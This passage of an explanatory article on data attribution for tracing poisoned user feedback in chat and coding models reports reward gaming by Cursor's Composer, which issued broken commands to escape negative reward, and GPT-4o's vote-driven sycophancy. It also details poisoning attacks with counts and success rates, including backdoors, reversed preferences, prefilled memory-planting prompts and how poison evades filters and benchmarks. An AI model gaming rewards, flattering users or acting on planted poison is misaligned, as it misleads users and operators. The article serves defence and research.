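# Using data attribution to detect users who poison a model that learns from feedback

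## How models learn from their users and how users can poison them

Companies that run chat assistants and coding tools retrain them on what people type, rate and accept, so anyone with an account can add to the training data. Most users give honest feedback, but a few may vote or write to make the next version recommend their product, repeat a false claim, produce insecure code or insult people. Feedback intended to make the model behave in ways its operator does not want is called poisoned feedback. An operator who notices the bad behaviour afterwards has to work out which of perhaps millions of logged exchanges produced it, and which accounts were behind them. Data attribution methods can help by estimating how much each training example caused a particular behaviour of the trained model.

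### One update cycle

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether a herbal supplement can replace their blood-pressure tablets. The model responds, and the user presses thumbs-down. The operator stores the prompt, the response and the vote together. An interaction is one such record that the operator may use for training.

The simplest kind of feedback is a thumbs up or down. Some assistants also show two responses side by side and have the user pick the better one. Users also give feedback, often without thinking of it as such, when they edit a response, complain about it in their next message, or accept a suggested line of code. A vote carries one bit and can only reward or punish something the model has already written, so a poisoner who wants to reward a false answer must first get the model to produce one, for example by asking for it in the prompt. An edit gives a poisoner more control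 because they can write the desired text themselves.

The operator gathers a batch of interactions, filters out duplicates and obvious junk, and turns the rest into a training signal, which is a score or comparison used to determine which responses training should make more likely. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a response. The operator saves the result as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training, then tests it and deploys it to all users. The update cycle, from collecting feedback to deploying a model trained on it, can take months or, at the company behind the coding editor Cursor, hours.

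Once the updated model is deployed, one person's vote on the blood-pressure answer affects the responses every user gets, though usually by a minute amount. Users then give feedback on the new model's responses, so an early push in one direction can affect the data collected in later cycles.

### From a vote to a change in the weights

Operators can update a model's weights from user reactions in several ways, and the method affects how hard it is to trace a behaviour back to a user.

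In the oldest method in common use for chat models, operators train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences to score responses. Given a prompt and two responses A and B, it assigns scores r(A) and r(B). The usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Poisoned feedback therefore affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model. If enough users choose answers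 that recommend the supplement, the reward model may come to score such answers highly in general, and the language model will then learn from scores on responses that no poisoner saw.

Preference optimisation drops the intermediate model and trains the language model directly on ratings or choices. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs in which a user chose A over B. It works with two copies of the language model, one that training changes and one that stays frozen as a reference. For each response it measures how much more probable the changing copy makes it than the frozen copy does, on a logarithmic scale. Call that quantity g. The loss for one pair, the number that training tries to reduce, is

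−log σ(β · [g(A) − g(B)])

where β is a constant that governs how strongly training holds the model near the reference. At the start the two copies are identical and the bracket is zero. Training widens it in favour of the chosen response.

Many products collect votes on single responses rather than comparisons between pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) was designed for that case. It compares g for the response with a baseline estimated from other examples in the batch, then makes the response more likely if the user liked it and less likely if the user did not. A poisoner can therefore attack KTO with only thumbs-up votes on well-chosen responses, without needing a rejected alternative for each one.

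In online reinforcement learning, a model is trained in rounds on responses it produces itself. Each response, or sequence of actions for a coding agent, is called a rollout. The reward may come from a reward model, an automatic test or what users did with the output. Training makes the better-rewarded rollouts more likely, and the updated model produces the rollouts for the next round. DPO and KTO usually run on a fixed set of interactions instead. This difference matters for tracing because a poisoned interaction that changes the model in round one also changes which rollouts the model produces, and can be rewarded for, in round two.

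### What data attribution asks

All of these procedures combine many users' contributions into one set of weights, and the finished checkpoint doesn't record which accounts influenced which weights. Data attribution addresses this by estimating how the model would behave if a given example had been left out of training.

To make that precise, the investigator first picks a target behaviour, a measurable output whose causes are to be traced, such as the probability that the model recommends the supplement. The ideal influence of an interaction z on that behaviour is then

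influence(z) = (behaviour after training on all the data) − (behaviour after training on all the data except z)

If the model recommends the supplement 30% of the time, and would have recommended it 29.9% of the time if trained without z, then z has an influence of 0.1 percentage points. A positive influence means that the interaction made the behaviour more likely.

Computing this exactly requires one complete retraining per interaction, which is infeasible for a large model and a million votes. Practical methods estimate it, and most use gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's loss on that example fastest. If training on z moves the weights in a direction that also raises the target behaviour, z gets a positive influence score. The estimates can be wrong, so an investigator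 with a short list of suspects would ideally check it by leave-out retraining, which means retraining the model without the suspected interactions to see whether the behaviour disappears.

A poisoner with no technical skill can exploit a weakness in single scores by submitting nearly the same interaction from many accounts. If fifty accounts do this, removing any one interaction may change almost nothing because forty-nine remain, while removing all fifty ends the behaviour. The effect of removing a set together is called its group influence, and it need not equal the sum of the separate effects. A high score also does not reveal a user's motive, since a pharmacist who corrects the model about blood-pressure tablets is trying to change it too.

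An operator with few users may be able to trace crude poison by reading the logs. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reproduced a comment by a developer whose chatbot "went casually racist" a day or two after its activation. The developer searched the logs, found one particularly vitriolic user and concluded that this person was the source. This is an anecdote, and the developer never tested the conclusion by removing that user's messages. The bot kept running, and its racism faded over some months but did not quite disappear. A company with millions of users cannot read everything, and a thumbs-up on a plausible but false medical answer is harder to spot than vitriol.

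### Weights, memory and retrieved documents

People say that an assistant has "learned" something in at least three situations, and gradient-based attribution applies to only one of them.

An assistant can use information from earlier in a conversation because the earlier messages are part of the input for its next response. Many products also have a saved memory, a list of notes about the user that the software inserts into later conversations. Other systems use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from the web or a company's files and add them to the input before the model responds. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Someone who plants a falsehood on a web page can mislead a retrieval system without affecting its training. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "abuse attacks" for inserting false information into a source that an AI then absorbs, and lists poisoning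 attacks separately. The weights change only when the operator trains on an interaction, which also changes how the model behaves for people who had no part in that interaction.

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a recent wave of attacks on assistants' memories, which it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Despite the similar name, these attacks differ from poisoning a model through the feedback it learns from. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services.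 The companies were ordinary businesses, and some of the tools were free, including a package of ready-made code marketed as a growth hack for search visibility.

Those 50 prompts were only attempts. Microsoft reported that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. A successful attempt is relatively simple to remedy. In Microsoft's Copilot, the planted instruction appears as a saved fact that the user can read and delete. Security teams can also search their logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". For retrieval, an investigator can start with the log of fetched documents. Gradient-based attribution would not help in either case, because there is no training example whose effect on the weights it could estimate.

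An instruction that a company plants in the memory of one user's assistant can also influence the model's weights. This happens if the assistant praises the company, the user honestly gives the response a thumbs-up, and the operator trains on that interaction. A company that finds it worthwhile to bias one user's assistant would gain much more from biasing the model that everybody uses.

### Tay: what users taught and what they dictated

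Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is doubtful evidence of poisoned training. Microsoft launched the bot, which imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it after about 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including praise of Hitler and a call for genocide.

Microsoft had advertised Tay as a system that learned from conversation, but the launch material does not make clear what kind of learning it meant. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the bot's official site: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported the obvious inference, that trolls had taught Tay hatred. However, Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific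 people, which sounds more like saved memory than retraining.

Much of Tay's worst output involved no learning. The bot had a function that made it repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". According to a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, users of the message board 4chan began baiting Tay at 11:00 on launch day and continued for hours, fairly unsystematically. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the function, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger at first claimed that Tay had added the dictated phrases to its vocabulary and reused them, but withdrew the claim later that day after looking for examples and finding none. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), based on a search through Tay's tweets, also attributes many of the nastiest to copying.

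Some of Tay's offensive tweets did not echo a user's words. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) takes this reply as evidence that Tay had internalised the trolls' language, but offers no other example. The blogger instead took it for the kind of garbled sentence that a text generator with a large vocabulary produces anyway. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argued that many of the replies that attracted attention were nearly exact repeats of older text, and that one duplicated a response from a month before. On that view, Tay's original training data was already toxic, and the bot may never have learned from its Twitter conversations.

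Microsoft could have said whether users poisoned Tay's training or exploited its repeat function, but it did not. In a blog post of 25 March 2016, "Learning from Tay's introduction", its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and blamed a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. Microsoft told the newspaper that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", which fits the repeat function at least as well as it fits poisoned training. An earlier statement to the trade publication eWeek, reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, referred to users abusing Tay's "commenting skills". The chief executive, Satya Nadella, came nearest to naming a mechanism. In remarks published by Quartz,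 he spoke of the need to withstand a "corpus attack" that pollutes the material an AI learns from, but he gave no details of how that had happened to Tay, if it had.

Microsoft never published how the attack worked, and no public count separates the tweets that users dictated from any that Tay had learned to write. Users dictated many of the worst ones. For the rest, no public evidence shows that users' messages had changed the model. The claim that they had still entered the security literature. In October 2020, Microsoft and the non-profit research organisation MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which they announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). A draft of its case studies, the Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, lists Tay as an instance of poisoned training data and cites only Lee's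 post. To establish that users' messages changed the model, someone would need the logs, the checkpoints from before and after the attack, and ideally a version of Tay retrained without the attackers' messages.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

There is firmer testimony about attacks on Gmail's spam filter. The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and users can correct it by reporting that a message is or is not spam. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter had learned. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

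This is coordinated poisoning, in which attackers spread poisoned feedback over many interactions or accounts to achieve one aim. They needed only a one-bit signal, which a thumbs-up also provides. Bursztein did not disclose how many accounts took part or whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, so the case shows that attackers try this against a deployed system, but not how well it works. Researchers have since measured the effect of poisoned feedback on language models in controlled experiments.

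Bursztein recommended three precautions that an operator can take without knowing who the attackers are. The first is to cap or discount the contributions of any one user or internet address, so that a small group cannot supply a large share of the training data. The second is to compare each new classifier with its predecessor before release, for instance by running both on the same traffic. The third is to require the new classifier to pass a test on a hand-picked "golden dataset" of attacks and normal messages. A cap per user is much less effective when the attacker controls many accounts, and Bursztein noted that such limits had themselves contributed to a black market in accounts and addresses.

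He also described the reverse tactic, in which people use feedback to get legitimate content punished. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to sink its ranking. He warned against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it, because Google had seen many cases in which attackers boosted innocent people's content to cover their tracks or to get those people penalised. The same caution applies to language models. If poisoned votes have taught a model to praise a supplement, the manufacturer is an obvious suspect, but the votes could also have come from a competitor who expected the manufacturer to be blamed.

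## What poisoned feedback has been shown to do

Controlled experiments, unlike the public accounts of Tay and Gmail's spam filter, can show how much poisoned feedback changed a model, because the researchers know which examples are poisoned. In many of these experiments, the attacker could do things an ordinary user can't, such as rewrite responses or choose which of other people's votes to reverse. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could only submit prompts and vote.

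### Teaching a falsehood through votes

In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. This works best when the model writes the false sentence about half the time, because the attacker can't upvote a sentence that never appears, and an upvote can hardly raise a probability that is already near 100%. In a stronger variant, the attacker also includes the question that future users are likely to ask, so that training links the false sentence to that question as well as to the request for a random choice.

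GPT-5 wrote the false sentence in 43% of trials. Two smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, wrote it in about 47% and 68%. At those rates, an attacker needs roughly 300 to 470 prompts to collect 200 upvotes, or six to nine prompts from each of fifty accounts.

The team built a training set that imitated an attacker's logs instead of attacking a live service. They assigned the votes by rule and mixed in examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, to represent honest users. They then trained Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, mostly using KTO. The results varied greatly with the kind of claim and test.

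| Target behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples | Test | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | From 5% to 51%, or 65% with the question added |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | From 34% to 80.7% |
| False financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Two options | From 34% to 73% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% |
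| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Claim about an invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | About 11% |
| Claim about an invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

In the two-option tests, the model had to pick either the truthful or the poisoned answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. A rise from 5% to 51% means the model went from nearly always rejecting the invented animal to accepting it about half the time. The false financial news started from a higher baseline, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up when asked vague questions about markets.

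The attack on facts mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to real use. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% poison, the model went back to its original answers. When half of a 10,000-example dataset was poison, it repeated false claims in 16% of answers, a result the researchers call preliminary. Insecure code was much easier to induce. After 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a check of the server's identity in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than they can replace its knowledge with a new concept. The two kinds of test are not strictly comparable, though, because the team trained the models for open-ended testing at a fifth of the learning rate and for three passes through the data instead of one.

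The DPO result is weaker and harder to interpret. The paper reports the two-option figure as 11% "relative to" the model before training, which could mean the final rate or the increase. It describes the effect as comparable to KTO's, but under either reading 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The experiment suggests that the attack can work under more than one training method, but not that it would be equally strong under each.

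Much of the effect does not carry over from the attacker's odd request to the plain question that other users ask. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the training data as approved responses to the plain question, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Users whose edits go into training can do nearly the same thing, so an operator that trains on edits faces a greater risk than the voting results suggest.

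### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

In the financial-news experiment, a hundred bad votes influenced the model even though they made up only about 1% of the data and honest feedback might have been expected to outweigh them. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because of the directions in which examples push the model's weights.

Suppose that each of n poisoned examples pushes the model by an amount a towards the target behaviour. Each of m clean examples also pushes it by some amount b, which can be positive or negative. To a first approximation, the total push is

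n · a + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ)

If the clean examples concern unrelated subjects, each has a small effect, pushing the model toward or away from the target behaviour about equally often, so these effects largely cancel out. Suppose 100 poisoned examples each push toward the behaviour by 1, and 10,000 clean ones each push by 0.1 in a random direction. The poisoned examples contribute a total of 100, while the clean ones typically contribute a total within about 10 of zero (0.1 × √10,000). But if the clean examples pushed against the behaviour by an average of 0.01 each, they would cancel the poison completely.

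The calculation also assumes that adding clean data doesn't change how much each poisoned example affects the model. This is roughly true when training goes through the data once in small batches and updates the weights after each batch, because more data then means more updates. If an operator fixed the number of updates and sampled examples from a larger pool, training would use fewer poisoned examples, so their share of the data would matter again.

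UltraFeedback is a general collection, so few of the clean examples are likely to have concerned the false headlines. On a real service, some honest users would ask about the stock market and vote down a report of a crash that never happened, which would work against the poison. An attacker should therefore do best on subjects that attract little other feedback, such as an obscure product. The experiment had no honest users voting on the attacked subject, so it does not measure how many would be needed to undo the damage.

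Stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected largely from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Although the larger models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smaller ones, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

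The team found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The cancellation argument applies especially well to backdoors, because honest data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the backdoor.

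The figure of 250 does not apply to votes. The pretraining attacker wrote whole documents, averaging 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a voter supplies one bit about text the model wrote. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Poisoned feedback enters during that later training, so there may be less training afterward to remove its effects.

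### Reversed preferences and rewritten responses

Researchers had poisoned preference data before anyone tested an attack by a user who can only vote on answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator reverses selected rankings so that the trained model writes longer answers, which take more compute to produce. The attack left the model's safety training intact. The team also built a version that lengthened answers only when a question contained a trigger word.

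*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how few reversed preferences it takes to corrupt a reward model. The attacker, who cannot alter the text, chooses a response to promote, finds comparisons in which the losing response closely resembles it, and reverses those labels. The researchers trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on a dataset of 30,000 question-answer pairs, labeled for which response was less harmful, and promoted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90 if all 30,000 were used, was enough to make that response score at least as high as its competitors in 100% of cases.

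Poisoning the reward model also corrupted a language model trained with it. The language model selected a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time when 1% of labels were reversed, and 99% of the time when 5% were reversed.

These figures come from a single run with an unusually well-informed attacker, who saw the whole dataset and could pick any label in it. The dataset also helped the attacker because it contained many identical responses, so reversing labels on one copy affected the score of the others. In simulated robot control, the same researchers needed far more poison. For two of the three robots, reversing 10% of the labels brought the success rate only slightly above 50%. A user with many accounts would have an even harder time, because the service decides which pairs to show them. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack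 on Offline RLHF* (2026), preference labels also affect the trained model less directly than numerical rewards do, so an attacker has more trouble predicting what a reversal will achieve.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the attacker rewrite preferred responses as well as reverse labels. They trained 21 models with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of a preference dataset so that a model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with a common short question. In another, they altered 5% of a different dataset so that the same question would make responses less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions.

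The first attack affected some models far more than others. Averaged over the four subjects, the share of responses that mentioned the planted subject rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Size does not explain the difference, since the increase was 67 points in Llama-2-7B and 12 in Llama-2-13B. An operator therefore cannot tell how vulnerable its own model is from results on another model.

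Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poison and the effect of the attack, meaning that the two form a straight line when one of them is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If that pattern holds, reducing the poison weakens the attack gradually, and no particular share separates harmless from harmful. This is consistent with the argument about counts, because in a dataset of fixed size the share and the count rise together.

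### Poison divided between two stages

Operators usually fine-tune a model on example responses and then train it on preferences, often with data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages for Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their attacker could replace refusals with harmful answers in the first stage and reverse preferences in the second.

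Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusals used in fine-tuning, about 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, with either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, then brought that rate close to zero. An operator who tested the model at that point would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

When the preference data was also poisoned, the backdoor returned. With the reward model, reversing 5% of preferences alone had almost no effect, but it worked on the larger models when fine-tuning had been poisoned too. Even the combination failed on the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. Under DPO, the gain from combining the two was modest. Reversing 1.5% of preferences alone produced harmful compliance on 92.8% of triggered requests, while poisoning 0.5% of refusals and 1% of preferences produced it on 100%. Sanderson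 and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

A service that fine-tunes on users' edits and then trains on their votes would let the same accounts poison both stages. If a test after one update found nothing wrong, the operator could not conclude that earlier poison was harmless, since later votes might revive it. However, when the researchers placed a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and training with a poisoned reward model, it largely suppressed the first backdoor.

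### When the reward comes from users

Sanderson and colleagues left out group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method of online reinforcement learning. Under GRPO the model writes several responses to one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In the version the researchers discuss, a computer scores the responses using a fixed rule. Because this uses no outside preference labels, they call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction".

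This is correct under the paper's two conditions, because the operator collects no votes for an attacker to corrupt. The first condition is that a single trusted operator runs the training. The paper cites an attack on decentralised GRPO, in which untrusted computers generate the responses. The second condition is that the score is rule-based, and many systems that learn from users do not meet it.

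GRPO can use scores from any source. For example, a coding assistant could receive 1 when a user accepts its suggestion and 0 when the user rejects it. Like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, a poisoner could then write prompts and choose which responses to reward. Online training may strengthen the effect, since each round can give the poisoner more insecure code to accept. Neither Sanderson and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested this setup, so we can't estimate from their experiments how many bad reactions it could withstand.

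### What a detector has to find

The smallest successful attacks through votes or reversed preferences used about 100 examples. If success also depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, in much larger datasets, 200 poisoned interactions among a million could be enough. Nobody has tested this for votes. Those 200 would make up 0.02% of the data, and an employee who read 1,000 interactions at random would usually see none of them.

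Someone reading the poisoned data might not notice the attack. A text search could find the odd random-choice requests in *LLM Hypnosis*, but the attack also worked with several other wordings. The false claims resembled ordinary headlines, such as one about an emergency rise in interest rates. Fu and colleagues had an independent reward model score their rewritten responses. Those that mentioned Starbucks averaged 60.4, compared with 59.1 for the originals, and those that mentioned Tesla averaged 59.5, compared with 60.6. A filter that discarded low-quality responses would have kept most of them. Reversed preferences are even harder to notice, because the text is unchanged and people legitimately disagree about which response is better.

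Wu and colleagues tried three automatic defences on their poisoned harmlessness data. One removed comparisons that looked statistically unusual, another removed those that an initial reward model fitted worst, and the third added randomness to the labels and then corrected for it. None weakened the attack much, even though the attacker had reversed only 0.3% of the labels.

General ability tests are no better at revealing the problem. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored 6.9-billion-weight model on eight standard benchmarks, and each score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Hillel and colleagues wrote false claims directly into Zephyr-7B's training data. After training, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests, but its score on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

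## What to record and which behaviour to trace

An operator can trace a fault to particular users only if it saved the right records before anyone noticed the fault. It also has to turn a complaint such as "the assistant now recommends the supplement" into a quantity it can compute from the model's weights.

### Records of interactions and updates

The operator has to keep the full prompt and response from each interaction, because an investigator computes the interaction's gradient by running the model on the exact text used in training. The prompt may also contain the only visible sign of manipulation. In the attack that Hilel and colleagues tested, that sign was the odd request to choose at random between two sentences, and a log with only the response and the vote would record only that a user approved of a headline. Some systems save storage by keeping a hash, a short code computed from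 the text, but nobody can recover the text from a hash. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, had only hashes for the original training responses and had to score newly generated ones instead.

The operator also needs to record how it converted each reaction into a training signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. An investigator who had only the users' reactions might have searched for a culprit among the users, though none of them had caused the problem. With the conversion rule and a list of discarded examples, the investigator could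 have found the real cause.

Each record needs an account identifier and a time, so that investigators can look for accounts that act together. It also needs to show which checkpoint generated the response and which training update used the interaction. Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours, so a user may react to a response from a model that Cursor has already replaced. Without both entries, investigators can't rule out interactions that entered training only after the fault appeared.

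Finally, the operator should save checkpoints from during training, along with the learning rate at each point. In the simplest kind of training, one step changes the weights w as follows:

w after = w before − (learning rate) × (gradient)

The same interaction therefore moves the weights ten times as far at a learning rate of 0.00001 as at 0.000001. Developers train most language models with a more complicated rule, such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. Investigators also need that record to reconstruct the step accurately.

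### How much storage this takes

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model by adjusting about 42 million added weights, so each interaction's gradient took up about 160 MB. They compressed it by shuffling the numbers, flipping the signs of a random selection, and adding the results together in 65,536 groups. Using the same shuffle and flips for every gradient approximately preserves the dot product, the sum of products with which attribution methods compare two gradients. At 4 bytes per number, the cost is

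65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 262 KB per interaction

262 KB × 1,000,000 interactions ≈ 262 GB per checkpoint

Ten checkpoints would take 2.6 TB, which fits on one hard drive. Uncompressed, a million of these gradients would take about 168 TB per checkpoint.

The compression has to cover the whole gradient. An early version of Nautiyal's software kept the gradient's first 65,536 numbers and dropped the rest. Those numbers corresponded to about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary, and the word he was trying to trace wasn't among them.

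Computing the gradients is a bigger burden than storing them. Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress 100,000 gradients, and then 92 seconds to calculate all the influence scores. At that rate, a million interactions would take more than four and a half days per checkpoint, although an operator could divide the work among many processors. The text of a typical interaction takes only a few kilobytes, so an operator can save storage and computation by keeping the text and the checkpoints, and computing gradients only when something looks wrong. This works only if the operator hasn't deleted the text by then.

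### Privacy and deletion

Complete records help an investigator but conflict with promises that providers make to their users. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* told users of its consumer products that when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but may do so when someone presses a thumbs button.

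The text is therefore available for a long time, but the record of which account sent it may not be. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects people who vote on sensitive conversations, but an investigator looking at 200 suspicious votes may be unable to tell whether they came from one account or 200. An operator could replace each ID with a random code and let only a few investigators see which code belongs to whom. But the code would still link each person's votes together, which is part of what the separation is meant to prevent.

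A poisoner could also wait for an update and then delete the chats, leaving their effect in the weights after the text had gone. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat leaves the company's back-end systems within 30 days and won't be used to train future models, but it remains part of models already trained and training runs already in progress. Anthropic keeps data associated with a vote for five years, but the article doesn't specify whether deleting the chat shortens that period. The company keeps conversations that its automated systems flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, though a vote for a plausible false headline would probably not trigger a flag.

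An operator might want to keep a conversation's compressed gradient after deleting the text, because the operator could still compare the gradient with a new target. But the gradient is derived from the deleted conversation, so the operator would have to determine whether its duty to delete data also covers the gradient.

### What first raises suspicion

Attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has noticed. The most systematic way to notice one is to run the same held-out tests on every checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues do this before each release of Composer. They also monitor the released model, which is how they noticed that it was editing code less often. It had begun to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

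Tests miss behaviours that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which probably amplified the problem. The pre-release tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs votes, so it was a poor check on a model just trained to earn them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them.

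Complaints can be useful even when they are vague. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" asked colleagues to include the word in their check, and they found that ChatGPT's use of it had risen by 175% after the model's launch. After a later release, they sorted responses by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 80 times as many mentions per response as the other settings combined. The team then compared training outputs with and without creature words such as "goblin", and found that the reward for a nerdy style usually favoured the outputs with those words. OpenAI itself had caused the problem. Its staff found the cause without using gradients because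 they had recorded the personality setting and the separate reward scores.

Poison aimed at an obscure product may never show up in general tests or complaints. To catch it, an operator can ask each new checkpoint the same questions on many narrow topics and look for sudden changes, but this produces false alarms. Suppose the operator samples 400 answers on each topic from each checkpoint, and the share that recommend a product rises from 2% to 5%. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 1% of the time, so following 1,000 such topics would produce about ten false alarms per update. Repeating the test with new samples removes most of them.

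The wording of the questions also matters. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an openly released model that refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Standard safety tests would have missed this behaviour because they leave out such instructions. Xiao and Aranguri found it by grouping training examples and changes in responses. This reverses the usual order, in which the behaviour is chosen first, and belongs with the scoring methods.

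### Turning a suspicion into a target

Investigators can count how often a model recommends the supplement, but gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change. The simplest is the log-probability of one bad answer. A language model gives each word (strictly, each token) a probability given everything before it, so

log p(answer) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + …

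This target is misleading when an update makes the bad answer more likely for an unrelated reason. Suppose an update teaches the model to be brief. The probability of "Yes, it can replace them" doubles from 1% to 2%, and the probability of "No, keep taking them" doubles from 10% to 20%. The log-probability of the bad answer rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and users who liked short answers may get the highest influence scores. The target can also miss a change if the model gives the same bad advice in other words.

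The margin between a bad and a good answer removes the shared change:

margin = log p(bad answer) − log p(good answer)

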